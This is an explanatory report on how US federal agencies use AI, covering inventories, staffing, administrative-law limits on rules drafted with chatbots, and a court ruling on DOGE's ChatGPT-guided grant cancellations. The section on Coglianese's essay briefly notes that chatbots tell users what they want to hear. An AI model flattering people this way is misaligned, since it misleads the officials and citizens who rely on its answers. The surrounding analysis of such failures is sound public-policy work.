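Evidence on the new memorandum is less encouraging. M-25-21 gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to document their safeguards for high-impact tools or stop using them. According to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), more than 85 percent of the high-impact tools in operation lacked some required information about risk measures in the 2025 inventory. The missing information may mean that a safeguard was absent or only that a form was incomplete, and many agencies published their inventories before the deadline.

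FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that several agencies revised their entries around the deadline, some adding detail and others removing the high-impact label. Neither Brookings nor FedScoop gives the number of tools that met the deadline. Even a high pass rate could be misleading, because the deadline no longer applies to a tool once an agency removes that label.

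### What the inventories count

Coglianese has cited rising counts of federal AI uses: 157 in 2020, more than 700 in 2023, and over 3,000 in his own database in July 2025. These counts don't form a single series. The 2020 count predates the official inventories, which Trump ordered in December of that year. The 2023 count matches the 710 uses in that year's inventory. The 2025 count must draw on more than the 2024 inventory, the latest available at the time, which had only about 2,100 entries. Agencies did not start publishing the 2025 inventory until January 2026.

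The 2025 inventory contains 3,611 uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* reports growth of 105 percent from 2024, while Brookings reports 69 percent. They use the same total for 2025 but different totals for 2024. Government Executive uses 1,757, and Brookings' percentages imply about 2,130. Neither explains its choice. OMB published at least two versions of the 2024 file, so the lower total may come from an earlier version.

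Even 69 percent probably overstates the growth in actual use. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that this was due to broader reporting of research projects, not a major change in how the agency used AI. The government would still have added about 1,000 entries without NASA, but the total also includes retired tools, which make up about 9 percent of the list, and many tools not yet in operation.

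Agencies classified 445 uses, or 12 percent of the total, as high-impact. In 2024 they had classified 351, or 16.5 percent, as rights-impacting or safety-impacting. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years and found that 85 percent of the previously flagged tools kept a high-risk label. Thirty-two lost it, including nine that the Justice Department used for law enforcement. In more than half of the downgrades, the agency said the tool was not "the principal basis" for a decision.

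OMB's wording is "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have several. An agency that asks whether its tool is the principal basis is applying a stricter test than OMB wrote, so fewer tools will count as high-impact. Within the Department of Homeland Security, Immigration and Customs Enforcement used the phrase to exclude tools, while Customs and Border Protection labelled tools high-impact even when they were not the sole basis for a decision. Friedler told FedScoop that it would be much easier to ask whether a tool is part of the decision-making process at all.

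### The loss of technical staff

OMB required training for people who operate high-impact tools in M-25-21, but only "strongly encouraged" agencies to recruit and keep AI specialists. Coglianese's 2023 standard puts skilled people first. He has not applied it to M-25-21, but by that standard, staffing is the weaker part of the current arrangement.

The organisers of Biden's modest hiring campaign expected about 250 hires by summer 2024 and planned 500 more by September 2025. Federal job postings that mentioned AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, according to Brookings, then fell as the Trump administration cut the workforce. From the start of 2025 to April 2026, the government advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required AI expertise.

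Many of the new specialists were also easy to dismiss. Federal employees have fewer protections during probation, which lasts up to three years, and at least a quarter of the AI-specific job postings since 2016 dated from 2024 or later. Brookings could not determine how many of the specialists left. The administration has since created the U.S. Tech Force, which brings in technologists for two years, but they may leave before a tool needs its second or third review.

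Agencies depend heavily on vendors. Contractors built or helped build 72 percent of the tools in operation for which agencies disclosed the developer. Coglianese had expected this reliance but thought agencies would still need their own experts.

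## Whether agencies may rely on AI to make or repeal rules

The safeguards in M-25-21 leave open whether an agency may let an AI tool shape a regulation. In January 2026, ProPublica noted that neither the memorandum nor Trump's AI orders explicitly called for using AI to write rules. Courts will mostly decide what is lawful under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law on how agencies make rules and other decisions.

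Coglianese thinks agencies should use AI more than they do. He also thinks that a chatbot's confident answer cannot by itself justify a rule.

### The case for using more AI

Coglianese argued for wider use of AI at a conference on July 8, 2025, which the George Washington Regulatory Studies Center's *Considerations for Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) summarises. He told the audience to ask "Compared to what?" and to judge AI against how government decides now, which is slow and sometimes biased. A prisoner had recently written to him that they would accept a decision by AI just to get their case resolved in reasonable time.

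His main example was Social Security disability benefits. Research has found that administrative law judges rule on these claims very differently, even within the same office, so a claimant's chances can depend on which judge hears the case. Coglianese, whose rule for officials was "trust but verify", suggested that a transparent algorithm could reduce bias and favouritism if the agency tested it well and kept monitoring it.

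The variation among judges shows that their decisions are inconsistent, but not that an algorithm would decide correctly. A tool that made the same mistake in every case would be perfectly consistent. An agency would also need some measure of the right answer, such as a careful second review of a sample of claims.

Dan Berkovitz, a former commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, raised a different problem on the same panel. When he worked on financial rules, many of the people affected wanted to talk to someone in government and were not satisfied with sending a letter. Even a very accurate AI tool would not give them that conversation.

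Coglianese also warned that day that some large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are "no more informed than asking one's own teenager a question", according to Government Executive's *Artificial intelligence could supercharge Trump's deregulatory push, but experts flag shortfalls*. He said they were generally poor at judging cause and effect, and so could not tell officials whether a regulation was working.

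### The ozone example

Coglianese developed this warning in *AI, Taxi Drivers, and Administrative Law*, an essay for a Yale Journal on Regulation blog. The Regulatory Review published a lightly edited version in March 2026 as *Administrative Law and AI's Overconfidence*. He compares chatbots to the occasional taxi driver who has a firm opinion on everything from potholes to world peace. Chatbots can state false information as fact (hallucination) or tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy).

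His legal argument rests on the arbitrary-and-capricious test, under which courts set aside agency decisions that lack reasoned support. The Supreme Court gave the standard account of the test in *State Farm* (1983), a case about the repeal of a car-safety rule. An agency fails the test if it:

- relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider
- entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem
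- gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence before it
- reached a result too implausible to put down to expertise or a difference of view

A court applying the test examines the agency's reasons and the evidence in its record, not whether the court would have chosen the same policy.

Coglianese applies this to the Environmental Protection Agency's national air quality standard for ozone, which is 70 parts per billion. He prompted ChatGPT, which recommended tightening the standard and, after further prompting, setting it at 60. He then asked whether the agency's head could lawfully issue a rule at 60 and cite only ChatGPT's answer, and concluded that the rule would fail.

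To defend the new standard, the agency would need a record showing that its officials had reviewed the evidence on ozone's health effects and considered alternatives, including staying at 70. It would also have to explain why it chose 60. If a commenter proposed 65, for example, the agency should be able to say why that would not protect people well enough. The Clean Air Act separately requires the agency to consult an advisory committee.

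A plausible reason can also be unlawful. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the agency may not consider costs when it sets these standards. If the agency adopted a chatbot's reasoning that 60 is justified because it is affordable, it would be relying on a factor that Congress had ruled out.

Agencies generally have to write a new rule to repeal an old one, so the same demands apply to deregulation. Coglianese says an agency rescinding an environmental standard would need basically the same analysis as one setting it.

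### What an agency can validate

Coglianese does not think the law bars agencies from using AI in rulemaking. He would let chatbots edit documents, sift public comments and do other work that agencies might give to junior staff or consultants. In theory, he also sees almost nothing inherently unlawful in using a well-validated tool to help make policy decisions. Validating a tool means showing with evidence that it does its task well enough.

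How an agency can show this depends on the task. If a tool does one narrow job thousands of times, the agency can compare its results with real outcomes or human decisions. There is no such record for the ozone standard, because the agency basically sets one national standard per pollutant. The choice also depends on judgments about consequences, so there is no set of correct answers to check the tool against. Coglianese concludes that, for now, an agency can validate a chatbot's policy advice only by doing some kind of regulatory impact analysis, in which it compares options and their likely effects, as agencies already do.

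This distinction is useful, but it divides rulemaking less neatly than the ozone example suggests. A human administrator's choice of 60 has no track record either, and the law instead requires the administrator to give reasons. Making a single rule also involves many repeatable tasks, such as extracting results from health studies, and an agency could test a tool on each of them.

Coglianese writes that if an agency has shown that a tool performs better than people, deliberately refusing to use it would "almost certainly" be arbitrary and capricious. He seems to mean that the agency would be knowingly choosing the worse method.

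He cites no court that has ruled this way, and "almost certainly" looks too strong. An agency might have defensible reasons to keep the human process, including cost, privacy or the wish for a personal hearing that Berkovitz described. The argument would be strongest if the tool were better on every measure relevant under the governing statute.

### Veterans' contracts and public comments

Coglianese cites, as an example of misplaced trust, a review of Department of Veterans Affairs contracts by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. DOGE staff asked a large language model to find contracts that were not "directly supporting patient care", and treated the results as candidates for cancellation. The model apparently flagged contracts for critical safety equipment and other valuable health services. The DOGE employee who wrote the code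 later said he would never recommend that anyone simply follow its output.

Government Executive, citing an earlier ProPublica investigation, reports that the tool inflated the value of some contracts from $35,000 to $34 million, an error a clerk could catch by reading the contract. Coglianese is more concerned about a failure that is harder to detect, which is that the model processed the text of each contract but did not assess whether hospital staff could do the work as well as the contractor. The episode illustrates the practical risk better than the legal one because it involved cancelling contracts rather than making rules.

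He is more positive about using AI to sort public comments. At a July 2026 panel, covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, he recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by category. He said language-processing tools now do essentially the same job "so quickly and rather effectively".

This fits his theory, since sorting comments is a repeatable task. But high average accuracy may not be enough. An agency must respond to significant comments, and a court can strike down a rule because the agency overlooked one, even if the tool sorted thousands of others correctly.

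Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, discusses how to check such tools in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026). An agency could have a model summarise the comments on an old rule and compare the result with its staff's analysis from the time. For a new rule, staff could pick a sample of comments they consider significant and see whether the model's summary includes them. Ascher thinks the agency should not use the model for this task if checking the summary takes as much work as reading all the comments.

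Another speaker on the July panel, Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, worried about deliberate misuse. For instance, officials could tell a tool to ignore every comment that mentions race. Accuracy tests would not prevent this, but requiring the agency to disclose its instructions to the tool might expose it.

### Which claims depend on the technology

Part of Coglianese's case depends on what models could do when he was writing, and that part is now dated. He reported that on New Year's Day 2026 Google's Gemini announced the winners of two college football games before they had started, and got one of them wrong. The example shows that a widely used tool could be confidently wrong, but not how often, and it is weak evidence about the best models at the end of 2026.

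He also wrote that tools like ChatGPT predict likely words and do not compare the consequences of different policies. This was a fair warning about asking a chatbot for a quick opinion, but it poorly describes the strongest systems of late 2026, which can search for evidence, run calculations and check their work over many steps. These systems could draft much of the policy comparison that Coglianese found missing. The July 2025 comparison with a teenager is also out of date for them. An agency would still have to test whether their drafts were good enough for a real rule.

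In the March version of the essay, Coglianese added "emerging agentic AI tools", which carry out tasks in several steps, to the tools whose answers would not be sufficient on their own, but he left the rest of the argument unchanged. The legal part still holds, because even a correct recommendation of 60 would leave the agency without a record. His prediction that officials will have to work "much like they already do" is less certain. If a model can produce a sound impact analysis, officials may spend much more of their time checking analysis than writing it.

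### Whether officials must do the reasoning themselves

Bridget Dooling would object to that change even if the analysis were good. She is a law professor at Ohio State University and a former career official in the White House office that reviews regulations. At the July 2025 conference, she said "we can't outsource" agencies' reasoning. She argued that the law requires agencies to do their own thinking, and that people deserve a government that does. She also called having a "human in the loop", someone who supervises the AI's work, "really, really weak sauce" for some tasks.

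Dooling thought AI made sense for checking whether companies follow existing rules, and she later told ProPublica that agencies should try the tools "with a lot of skepticism". She and Coglianese would both reject the ozone rule that cites only ChatGPT. They seem to disagree about a tool that has proved reliable. Coglianese would in theory let it help make the policy decision, whereas Dooling's objection does not depend on the tool making mistakes.

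In *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*, Ascher and Lewis combine the two positions. Like Coglianese, they want agencies to validate their tools. Courts already require an agency that uses a mathematical model to explain its assumptions and defend its method. Ascher and Lewis argue that an agency using a language model should likewise explain how it chose the model, what prompts it used and why it considers the results reliable.

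They also think the law requires officials to deliberate, which is closer to Dooling's view. The Act requires agencies to consider what the public submits, and courts expect them to examine the relevant data. Ascher and Lewis contrast these requirements with a DOGE proposal to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. The proposal allowed 12 minutes for a person to review each AI-generated proposal and a hundredth of a second for each public comment.

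Both essays quote an old appeals court decision that places "ultimate responsibility" for policy on the agency and not on its computer. Coglianese thinks an agency shows this responsibility, in the end, by validating the AI tool. Ascher and Lewis read the line as supporting substantive human involvement throughout the process.

The text of the law gives Ascher and Lewis some support, but their standard would be hard to enforce. Courts usually judge an agency by its written record and avoid questioning officials about how they reached a decision. That record might not show that an official approved a well-written AI draft without reading it. Agency heads also rely on drafts by staff and consultants, so the law cannot require the person who signs a rule to have done all the thinking. Ascher and Lewis call their analysis provisional, and Ascher later described the arguments against rubber-stamping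 as reasonable but untested.

### The Transportation Department's plan

The Transportation Department may provide a test of whether agencies may rely on AI to make rules. ProPublica reported that in December 2025 the department showed more than 100 employees how to draft rules with its version of Gemini. According to people who attended, the presenter said the tool could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The tool produced a sample proposal that resembled a real one but seemed to lack the text of the regulation itself.

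At a meeting the next month, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough", he said, according to the meeting notes. A staff member told ProPublica that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

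One employee recalled the presenter calling most of a rule's preamble "word salad". An agency explains its reasons in the preamble, so courts read it most closely under the arbitrary-and-capricious test. *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans* (Ascher, 2026) argues that rules written this way are especially likely to contain the errors courts look for.

A fast first draft is not unlawful in itself, and staff could add the evidence and analysis later. Fewer people would be available to do so, since the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees, including more than 100 lawyers. It is also unclear how far the plan extends, as two administration technology officials doubted the department's claim to be leading a broader federal effort, and one called it "a marketing thing". Coglianese did not mention the plan in his essay, but by his reasoning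 the department would have to defend its analysis however quickly it produced the draft.

### What the Learned Societies ruling decided

On May 7, 2026, a federal district judge in New York ruled on DOGE's April 2025 cancellation of more than 1,400 humanities grants. Officials had let ChatGPT's answers guide the cancellations (McMahon 2026, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*).

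A DOGE staff member pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked whether each related "at all to DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. He requested a yes or no and an explanation under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague read the grant applications. ChatGPT flagged the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany. It also flagged a discussion series on Chinese American veterans, but not a similar programme for veterans in West Texas. The endowment's acting chairman, who did not know that the staff member had used ChatGPT, tried to save some of the grants, but DOGE overruled him.

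McMahon held the cancellations unlawful on three grounds. Congress had not authorised DOGE to make them. DOGE had violated the First Amendment by penalising grants for their perceived viewpoint and their association with the Biden administration. It had also violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by selecting grants according to race, religion, sex and similar characteristics.

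The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any classification by viewpoint. McMahon rejected this argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers. She wrote that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they become its own for constitutional purposes.

McMahon did not decide the claims under the Administrative Procedure Act. Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether district courts could hear such claims about cancelled grants, and the plaintiffs had already won the same relief on other grounds. The ruling therefore does not apply the arbitrary-and-capricious test to a chatbot's output. It also concerns grants, and agencies follow different procedures for grants than for rules. McMahon did not forbid agencies to use ChatGPT, and DOGE would have lacked authority even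 if its staff had chosen every grant to cancel without it.

Judging by the ruling, an agency that adopts a language model's reasons for a rule will probably have to defend them as its own. In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) concludes more broadly that plans to outsource regulatory decisions to language models "will not work". That may prove right, but it goes further than the ruling.

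The case also bears on a question Berkovitz asked in 2025, whether an agency would have to publish its AI queries in the record of a decision. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which revealed the use of AI. In December 2025 McMahon ordered it to complete the record, which she said must include everything the decision-makers directly or indirectly considered. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents, including material on ChatGPT.

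By that reasoning, prompts and answers that shaped a rule would also belong in its record. An agency might reply that asking a chatbot is like talking to staff, and those conversations usually stay out of the record. McMahon's decision does not bind other courts. The equal protection question is before a federal appeals court, according to *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*, a page on the case by the Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group.
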